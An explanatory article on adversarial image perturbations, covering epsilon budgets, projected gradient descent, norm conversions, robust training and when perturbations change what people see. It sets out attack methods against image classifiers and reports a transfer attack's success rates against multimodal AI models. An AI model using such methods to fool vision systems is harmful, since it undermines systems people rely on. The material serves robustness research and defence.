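# Can small, bounded changes to an image alter what it appears to show? Epsilon budgets, colour channels and adversarial perturbations

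## What is a bounded perturbation, and when does it count as semantically meaningful?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that an attacker computes to alter a model's output. In the best-known cases, the image looks unchanged to a person, but a neural network puts it in an absurd category. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such images adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They slightly altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, had classified correctly. AlexNet then labelled every altered photograph they showed an ostrich.

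Limiting the size of a change to an image does not determine what the change looks like. Most research on the subject treats the change as noise without content, and it often is. But Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found altered images, all within a standard size limit, in which people also saw the wrong object.

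### Images, classifiers and attacks

A digital colour image is an array of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and in the usual 8-bit format each runs from 0 to 255. Software generally divides them by 255, so they run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes such as cat, horse and ship, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, which we call x.

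A classifier is a function that takes an image x and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly a classifier with internal parameters θ does on an image x whose correct label is y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps θ fixed and changes the image to raise it. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for every colour value, how steeply the loss rises or falls as that value increases.

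An adversarial example is usually defined as an image x + δ, where x is an image that the network classifies correctly, δ is a perturbation of limited size, and the network gives a different answer for x + δ than for x. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a broader definition, which includes any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however much it differs from an ordinary picture. An attack is targeted if it must produce a particular wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, and untargeted if any wrong answer counts as success.

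### The budget and the search

The commonest limit is

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any single colour value and ε is the budget. With ε = 8/255, a common setting for CIFAR-10, every red, green and blue value in the picture may move by up to 8 steps in either direction, and all of them may do so at once.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based this limit on the precision of the file format. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to one. They also used a linear model to explain why tiny changes can have large effects. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the most effective direction changes the output by εmn. No input changes by more than ε, but the effect on the output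 grows with the number of inputs, so it can be large for an image, which has thousands.

Their fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

δₜ₊₁ = Proj[ δₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δₜ, y)) ]

Here α is the step size, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every colour value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full α. Proj returns the result to the budget by setting any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. A second clip keeps the colour values themselves between 0 and 1, because a file cannot store anything brighter than full brightness. (For a targeted attack, the search lowers the loss on the chosen label instead.)

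Suppose that, for one pixel in the middle of such a search, the gradient is positive for red and green and negative for blue. The budget is ε = 8/255, and the step size is α = 2/255, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used in training. The values below are in units of 1/255.

| Stage | Red | Green | Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original pixel | 250 | 120 | 60 |
| Current pixel | 254 | 127 | 57 |
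| After a step of 2 | 256 | 129 | 55 |
| After projection to within 8 of the original | 256 | 128 | 55 |
| After the clip to 0–255 | 255 | 128 | 55 |

Green has reached the limit set by the budget and red has reached the top of the valid range, but blue can still change further. The perturbation at this pixel is now +5 in red, +8 in green and −5 in blue.

PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and careful evaluations run it several times. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, used 20 steps and three random starts and kept the worst result for each image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD remains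 the standard reference attack for ℓ∞ robustness. Its formula raises the loss without taking into account whether a person would see static or a horse in the result.

Some studies limit the ℓ2 norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Two changes with nearly the same ℓ2 norm can have very different ℓ∞ norms. If every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image moves by 8/255, the ℓ∞ norm is about 0.03 and the ℓ2 norm is about 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white gives almost the same ℓ2 norm, 1.73, but an ℓ∞ norm of 1, the largest possible. Szegedy and colleagues used the ℓ2 norm in their original search, but they chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation that produced it, rather than setting a limit in advance.

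### Standard and robust models

A standard model learns from unaltered images only. A robust model learns to keep its answer under bounded perturbations, usually through adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most on each training image, in practice with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training on those attacked images, where E is the average over the data. Robustness is a matter of degree. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of test images correctly under their strongest attacks, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024 against a standard set of four attacks. The label y in the formula stays the same even if δ changes what the picture shows. Goodfellow and colleagues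 compared the procedure to asking a labeller about new images, except that this labeller "copies labels from nearby points".

### Visible, meaningful, realistic

Visibility, semantic meaning and realism are separate properties. A change is visible if a person can detect it, and semantically meaningful if a person reads it as content. An altered image is realistic if a person accepts it as an ordinary, unedited picture. A visible change therefore need not look like anything in particular, and a large change need not make the picture look fake. Judging visibility involves a comparison with the original, at least in principle, whereas a viewer can judge realism without having seen the original. Gilmer and colleagues drew similar lines between attacks that must be indistinguishable from the starting image, attacks that must preserve its content, and attacks that only need to avoid looking suspicious.

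Goodfellow and colleagues give an example of a perturbation that is visible but not semantically meaningful. They trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then perturbed the digits with ε = 0.25, or about 64 of the 255 steps. This raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A change of that size is easy to see, but people can still read the digits easily. For a linear model, the perturbation is just the pattern of signs of the model's weights, and here that pattern has no recognisable connection with 3s or 7s.

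Changes that people barely notice can still carry some meaning. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two copies of one photograph. One copy had a perturbation towards a class absent from the picture, such as cat, and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. Participants had unlimited time to pick the more cat-like copy. With budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, they picked the unflipped version a few percentage points more often than chance. A casual viewer would either miss such perturbations or take them for imaging noise.

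The third combination, a large change that looks natural, is harder to establish. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) sets no limit on the size of the perturbation and uses an automatic colourisation network to recolour photographs. The method tends to recolour things that can be almost any colour, such as umbrellas, rather than things that normally have one colour, such as grey roads. The researchers showed workers an original and its recoloured version side by side for three seconds and asked which was realistic. Workers who could not tell the difference would choose the recoloured version 50% of the time. They chose it 47.6% of the time for the most constrained variant of the method and 42.7% for the least constrained.

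*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested the same attack under stricter conditions, and it failed. The study recruited 346 participants across six attacks. After passing checks for colour blindness and comprehension, they rated real and altered images one at a time on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". None of the six attacks came within 0.2 points of real photographs, the study's margin for equivalence. This doesn't directly contradict the result from Bhattad and colleagues, because the two tests differed. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a robust model, which plausibly forces larger changes than the standard model Bhattad and colleagues attacked, and rating images without a three-second limit gives people more chance to become suspicious. The recolourings show that a large change can still look realistic at a quick look, but not that such images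 generally pass as photographs.

### Three grades of meaningful change

"Meaningful" covers a wide range of effects. A slight bias towards another class, like the one Veerabadran and colleagues measured, is at the weak end. Their participants chose between two pictures without a cat in them, and the perturbation influenced some of their choices without making them mistake either picture for a cat.

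A stronger change adds a recognisable feature, such as whiskers on a dog, that viewers can point to while still calling the animal a dog. The strongest change leads people to name a different category when they look at the picture without time pressure. Evidence for a weaker change does not establish a stronger one. For example, a forced choice between two images can reveal a bias even if nobody sees a new object.

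An "invalid adversarial image" is an attacked image that no longer clearly shows the class given by its original label, so the term covers more than one of these grades. Bartoldson and colleagues divided their invalid images into deceptive ones, which depict an object of the wrong class, and ambiguous ones, which depict nothing clearly. Only the deceptive images have changed category, because an ambiguous image has lost its old content without gaining any new content.

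### The assumption about the true label

When a network changes its answer on a perturbed image, the new answer is an error only if the original label is still correct. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that it is, writing that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes this an explicit condition, counting x + δ as an adversarial example only if a person would put it in the same class as x. Most working definitions omit this condition and check only the network's answer and the size of δ.

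Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give a practical reason for this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The broad definition compares the network's answer with the label a human would give the altered image, and an automatic search has no access to that label. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a similar reason for using the ℓ∞ bound, namely that "visually indistinguishable" is hard to define rigorously. The bound therefore restricts the attacker and also substitutes for a human judgement that nobody collects.

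The norm of a perturbation is generally a poor stand-in for how much it changes what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues pasted a pineapple over the goldfinch in a photograph, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19, and then added random noise of the same norm to the original. The noisy picture still shows a goldfinch. They also proved that building a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a measure, one could classify any picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

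When the budget is large enough to turn an image into one of another class, the training formula rewards a classifier for keeping a label that is now wrong. Tramèr and colleagues examined a handwritten-digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee that, on 87% of test images, no perturbation up to ε = 0.4 could change its answer from the original label. They altered digits by hand within that budget until most people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 12% of these images, about the same as guessing, because it kept the original labels, as guaranteed.

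A budget of 0.4 is 102 steps out of 255, far more than researchers normally allow for photographs, and digits are simple shapes, so a few strokes can turn one into another. The result proves that the assumption can fail, but only human viewers can settle whether it also fails at 8/255 or below, and on which images.

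## How much change does an epsilon budget allow?

Research on adversarial images often uses four budgets: 0.3 for MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits; 8/255 for CIFAR-10; 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that classifiers usually receive at 224 by 224 pixels; and 16/255 for transfer attacks, in which an attacker computes a perturbation on one model to fool another. Researchers mostly chose these numbers by eye or copied them from earlier work. How much a given budget permits depends on the size of the image and on how the attacker arranges the changes.

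### Where the numbers come from

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.25 for digits but only 0.007 for a photograph. The smaller value is the smallest step in an 8-bit image, measured on the colour scale of GoogLeNet, the network they attacked.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) chose the limit of 16/255 by looking at attacked images. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, they attacked 50,000 ImageNet photographs with budgets from 2/255 to 128/255. Near the top of that range, the one-step fast gradient sign method made images unrecognisable even to people. For their remaining experiments they stayed at or below 16/255, where the attacks still caused many errors and the perturbations were "only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)". They presented this as an observation rather than the result of a test on viewers.

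The same three researchers then ran a contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organisers drew a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps at random for each batch of 100 images. Entrants had to fool defences they could not inspect, so their attacks had to transfer. A similar contest the next year kept the range from 4 to 16 so that distortions would stay visually imperceptible, according to *CAAD 2018* (2018). By 2019 the contest's upper limit had become a reference value. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) used 16/255 as the "competition distortion bound", though it doubled the budget for targeted attacks.

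Attackers also have a practical reason to keep the larger budget. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a transfer attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with 100 image pairs. On average, the attack succeeded 4% of the time at 4/255, 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. The study uses 16/255 by default and describes 32/255 as far above the conventional limit for imperceptible changes.

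For a while 16/255 was also the usual budget for testing robust models on ImageNet. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) argued that a budget this large probably changes what people see. In its example, an attack on a robust model removed the kerb beside a bobsled and imprinted faint images on the white background. Training at 16/255 also reduced accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs, by 20% to 25% depending on the network in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019). *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) described 4/255 as "common practice" for ImageNet, but it cited earlier papers and gave no argument for the number. A smaller budget eases both problems, but that doesn't explain why the field settled on 4/255 rather than 3/255 or 6/255.

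Mądry and colleagues used the other two budgets, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, in 2017. They wanted the permitted changes to capture "perceptual similarity" but gave no argument for either number. A digit can stay legible under a budget of 0.3, or about 77 steps, because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and black can rise only to 0.3 while white can fall only to 0.7. Mądry and colleagues pointed out, when criticising an earlier test at 0.7, that an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that attempts to retrain their digit classifier at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 failed above 0.3.

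Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, turned these habits into a standard. Their public leaderboards use 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class sibling CIFAR-100, 4/255 for ImageNet, and an alternative ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the two CIFAR sets. They took the thresholds from the literature and described them as chosen so that the true label should stay the same. That is a different requirement from invisibility, and earlier papers had done little to check either one. (At 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues later estimated, about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels.)

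The same values were still in use in 2026. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models on the leaderboards, 98 of them in the CIFAR-10 track at 8/255. *SORA* (2026) follows earlier work in using 8/255, but lowers it to 3/255 for greyscale tissue images to keep the changes imperceptible and avoid altering the true label. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 and repeats its main comparison at 8/255.

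Some researchers now make more careful claims about these budgets. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which attacks models that take both images and text, reports its main results at 8/255 but makes "no claim of invisibility". It found that its perturbations averaged 0.067 on LPIPS, an automatic estimate of how different two images look. A harmless two-pixel crop and resize scored 0.074, and saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG scored 0.006.

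### Converting between norms

An ℓ∞ budget limits each colour value separately, so the total change it permits grows with the image. If all n colour values move by the full ε, then

‖δ‖₂ = ε√n

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 colour values (√n ≈ 55), and a 224×224 image has 150,528 (√n ≈ 388). Conversely, dividing an ℓ2 norm by √n gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per colour value. The table shows the results of both conversions, with colour values running from 0 to 1.

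| Budget | Image size | Largest ℓ2 norm | Root-mean-square change at that norm, in steps of 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 32×32 | 1.74 | 8 |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 32×32 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 224×224 | 6.1 | 4 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 224×224 | 12.2 | 8 |
| ℓ∞ 16/255 | 224×224 | 24.3 | 16 |
| ℓ2 2 | 224×224 | 2 | 1.3 |
| ℓ2 30 | 224×224 | 30 | 20 |

A budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 norm seven times as large on a 224×224 image as on a 32×32 one, though the limit on each colour value is the same. Comparing raw ℓ2 norms across image sizes is therefore misleading. A norm of 30 on a 224×224 photograph is 60 times the RobustBench value of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, but the average change per colour value is only about nine times as large. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) put the typical ℓ2 distance between two ImageNet images at about 130. At 224×224 that is about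 85 steps per colour value, and a perturbation of norm 30 is a little under a quarter of that distance.

Individual colour values can change by more than the root-mean-square figure, which is an average, because an ℓ2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change. With a norm of 0.5, an attacker could move a single colour value by half its range, or move every value in a 9×9 patch by 8 steps and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. A norm of 30 could turn a 17×17 patch from black to white.

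Studies that report both norms therefore run two different tests. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) evaluates its models with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 2, but changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 norm three times that second budget. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel treats an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 as a weaker threat than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which fits the average changes of 2.3 and 8 steps.

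### Why coherent patterns get more from a budget

Neither the ℓ∞ norm nor the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation depends on where the changes are in the image. Randomly shuffling the perturbation's entries would leave both norms the same, but any shape in it would disappear.

Suppose an attacker changes one colour channel by 8 steps at each of the 64 pixels in an 8×8 block. If each change is randomly up or down, the changes largely cancel, and the block's average typically shifts by about 8/√64 = 1 step. If all 64 values move up, the average rises by 8 steps. In general, random changes of size ε shift the average of a k×k block by about ε/k, while changes in the same direction shift it by ε regardless of the block's size.

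A person looking at a picture from a distance, or at a thumbnail, sees something close to its block averages. Shrinking a 224×224 photograph to 28×28 by averaging would reduce random noise of 8 steps to about 1 step but leave an 8-step patch as strong as before. Random changes also partly cancel in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, where their effect grows only with √n, while the effect of an aligned perturbation grows with n, the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and weights of similar size, the aligned perturbation has about 55 times the effect of a typical random one.

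An attacker can also double the contrast by changing both sides of a line. Raising one region by 8 steps and lowering its neighbour by 8 draws a 16-step edge across a flat grey wall. Doing the reverse erases an existing edge of up to 16 steps. At 16/255 the limit is 32 steps, which helps explain the vanished kerb in the bobsled picture. A shape drawn on the white background could differ from its surroundings by at most 16 steps, because white can only get darker.

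Attacks use some of their budget on broad patterns. In their contest report, Kurakin and colleagues note that adversarial perturbations tend to look like fine-grained noise to people, but that blurring them often reveals significant low-frequency components, which vary over larger areas. They suggest that people may just notice the fine grain more.

### How far apart are the classes?

One argument for the customary budgets is that they are small compared with the distance between images of different classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured that distance in four datasets. For each training image, and then for each test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the smallest distance they found, with the equivalent in steps of 1/255 in brackets. SVHN contains photographed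 house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a nine-class version of ImageNet, here at 64×64 pixels.

| Dataset | Budget in the study | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 (26) | 0.737 (188) | 0.812 (207) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8) | 0.212 (54) | 0.220 (56) |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8) | 0.094 (24) | 0.110 (28) |
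| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 (1.3) | 0.180 (46) | 0.224 (57) |

The training figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. In every row the distance is more than twice the budget, so an attacker cannot turn two images of different classes into the same image. Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can then, in principle, be both accurate and robust. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can give each image the label of the nearest class, and a perturbation smaller than r cannot move an image closer to another class than to its own.

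*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) sets the budget at half the smallest distance between classes. On the CIFAR-10 training images that would be 27/255, more than three times the usual value. The study states that its rule does not depend on whether people notice the change. A budget of 27/255 is also close to the point at which a picture may stop showing its class. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) judged from its own CIFAR-10 examples that PGD perturbations become visible above 16/255 and that people no longer recognise the class above 30/255.

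A large distance between dataset images does not prove that every image inside the budget keeps its label. The measurement covers only collected images, of which CIFAR-10 has 60,000. With a budget of 8/255, each colour value can take 17 settings (unless it is near black or white), so an attacker starting from one photograph can reach about 17³⁰⁷², or 10³⁷⁸⁰, different images. The nearest photograph of another class may be 54 steps away, but that distance does not show what those other images look like. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that separation shows only whether a sample of another class lies within the radius.

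The ℓ∞ distance between two images can also be large when both show the same thing, because it measures only the largest difference in any one colour value. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change colour values at a sharp edge by 100 steps or more without changing what the photograph shows.

MNIST provides a direct counterexample. The closest two training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, yet Tramèr and colleagues used changes of at most 0.4 to make digits that most people read differently. Images of another class can therefore lie within that radius even when the dataset contains none. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern actual data rather than the full distribution of possible images. Their theorem also assumes that the original label remains correct throughout the budget, which is the assumption in question here.

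### A budget that grew by accident

All of this assumes that a perturbation stays within its stated budget. In 2024 a published attack exceeded its budget without its authors noticing. It targeted "ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that shows a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. The first version of the paper reported that the attack reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero at 8/255.

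Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the result to an error in the code. Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error after failing to reproduce the attack. The code ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and limited the perturbation correctly within each round, but each new round treated the previous round's output as the original image. If a colour value starts at 60 and the attack keeps pushing it upwards, it reaches 68 after the first round, 76 after the second and 84 after the third, although no single round breaks the limit of 8. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was about 15.8 steps after two rounds, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255. In one image Fort published, the perturbation measured 83/255 and was plainly visible.

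The correct procedure keeps the original image, x₀, as the reference in every round. If x′ is the image that the search proposes, the next image is

x_new = clip[ x₀ + clip(x′ − x₀, −ε, ε), 0, 1 ]

Ordinary PGD uses the same two clips. In the example, the second round could produce a value of 76, but the projection would return it to 68.

The corrected version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges the bug and reports new attacks that respect the budget. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, had left the defence with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The researchers lowered accuracy further by attacking a copy of the defence that combined predictions with a plain average instead of its unusual rule, and by averaging gradients over the defence's random noise. With more steps and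 a different loss, accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, measured on 100 test images from each.

So the near-zero result did not hold, but the defence still lost most of its apparent robustness. Fort judged the defence more favourably after measuring a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version of the model. The two sides tested different versions, so their figures can both be right. Fort also found that some successful attacks within 8/255 changed what viewers thought they saw. The images from the faulty code could not have supported this finding, because their perturbations were up to 20 times too large.

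An attack may exceed the budget during its search as long as the final image is within it. One of the corrected attacks by Zhang and colleagues uses a limit of 3ε for the first 30% of its steps, 2ε for the next 30% and ε for the rest. To verify the final distance, they recommend saving the attacked images to disk and evaluating them with a separate script. The organisers of the 2017 contest enforced the limit by projecting every submitted image back into the permitted range around its clean original before running the defences on it.

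An attack can also fail to use the budget it has. At 255/255, an attacker can replace the whole image, so no classifier should keep any accuracy. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in vote counting, found that a network still had 16% accuracy after one iterative attack with this budget, because the network's gradients were not useful for guiding the search.

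## Why do some bounded perturbations look like noise and others like objects?

A perturbation's appearance depends mainly on which network the attacker targets and how the search works. PGD adds whatever patterns affect the network's answer, including patterns that mean nothing to a person. Attacks on a network that relies on outlines and ears tend to draw those features, while attacks on one that relies on fine texture look more like static.

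### The picture in a linear model's weights

A linear model multiplies each colour value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classes by whether the total is positive or negative. As with the handwritten 3s and 7s earlier, the most effective ℓ∞ perturbation is ε times the sign of each weight. With an ℓ2 budget, it is proportional to the weights themselves. Both perturbations follow the pattern of the weights, so they look like an object only if that pattern does.

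The two norms can still produce perturbations that look quite different. Suppose 300 colour values forming a shape each have a weight of 1, and another 2,700 have random weights of +0.05 or −0.05. Under an ℓ2 budget, each value in the shape changes 20 times as much as each value outside it, so the shape stands out. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every value changes by ε, so static of equal strength surrounds the shape, even though the static contributes less than a third of the effect on the model's output. PGD's sign step similarly amplifies weak, irregular gradient entries in deep networks.

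*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial problem in which the most accurate classifier gives weight to thousands of nearly random inputs. The label is +1 or −1. One feature matches the label 95% of the time. The other d features are random numbers with a variance of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature alone gives the right answer about 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and it gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely more on the weak features than on the strong one. An attacker with a budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from +0.03 to −0.03, which reduces accuracy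 to about 0.1%. This shift is so small compared with the features' ordinary random variation that anyone inspecting them would see nothing unusual.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, even under attack with any budget below 1. To fool it, an attacker has to change the one feature that visibly indicates the class. Tsipras and colleagues proved that near-perfect accuracy on unaltered data rules out high accuracy under attack in this setting. A classifier that scores 99% on unaltered data can score at most 19% under attack. They saw a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold.

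### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real photographs contain weak features of this kind. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and robustly useful if

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

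A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse the correlation within the budget.

Their main experiment used training images whose labels looked wrong. For each photograph, they picked a new class, computed a small perturbation that made a standard network choose it, and relabelled the photograph with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat" but look almost identical to the original to a person. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

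| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class for each original class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the random version, a little visible information about the new label could leak into the images, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind. Leakage can't explain the result of the fixed version, because if every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will give wrong answers on the test photographs. The network trained on the fixed version still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so the perturbations must have contained information about the classes that also holds for real photographs.

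In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues compared what standard and robust networks respond to. They took an image unrelated to a chosen training photograph and altered it until a trained network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the photograph. When they used a standard network, the result still looked mostly like the starting image, so matching the network's internal response took little visible change. A new network trained on such images was accurate but had almost no robustness. When they used a robust network instead, ordinary training on the resulting images produced a model with good accuracy even under attack.

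Adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features because the attack in the inner step of its formula turns them against the correct label. Any weight the network gives them then increases the loss. Ilyas and colleagues worked this out for two bell-shaped classes, centred on +μ and −μ, with an ℓ2 attacker. If the features vary independently, the standard classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance, σ². Robust training behaves as if the variance were larger:

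σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where the 1/λ terms become more important as the budget grows.

Suppose the first feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. They predict the class equally well, because each mean is one standard deviation from zero. The standard classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10, so its gradient points almost entirely along the second feature, 79° away from the line joining the two class centres. Following that gradient mostly changes a small detail. With λ = 1, the robust weights are about 0.38 and 0.09, and the angle shrinks to 8°, so following the robust classifier's gradient moves an example towards a typical member of the other class.

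Researchers disagree about how much of the noise these features explain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A perturbation could then exploit a meaningful part of the image without looking like anything recognisable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features should be called useful at all, and proposes a harder test. If they are as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

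Some perturbations probably exploit no feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that could not teach a new network anything that carried over to real photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. Noise-like perturbations can therefore contain real class information that people miss, or none.

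### The budgets behind the class-like pictures

Tsipras and colleagues also compared attacks on standard and robust deep networks. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features of the image, while the standard networks' gradients looked like noise. With the same budget, PGD attacks on the standard networks produced what looked like noisy copies of the original, but attacks on the robust networks produced pictures that often looked like examples of another class.

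The budgets were the same, so the difference must come from the networks. But most of the budgets were far larger than those used to train the robust networks.

| Dataset | Norm | Budget in training | Budget for the pictures | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 (77/255) | 0.3 (77/255) | 1 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 32/255 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
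| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 1.3/255 | 64/255 | 50 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

At 64/255, an attacker can draw an edge of 128 steps across a flat grey area, half the range from black to white. The ℓ2 budget of 4.7 for CIFAR-10 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 22 steps per colour value. Tsipras and colleagues chose these values to make the changes visible, and note that perturbations this large could change an image's true class.

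They also blended each original image gradually into its attacked version, and the result looked like a smooth transition between classes. For the CIFAR-10 images with a 32/255 budget, the image a quarter of the way along differs from the original by at most 8/255. It would show only a faint version of the final change, though an attack designed for 8/255 might produce a clearer change within that limit.

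### Why a robust network's gradient looks meaningful

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that robust training builds in an assumption about human vision, that people generally ignore small changes to pixel values. A network that learns to ignore them too should rely on features more like the ones people use.

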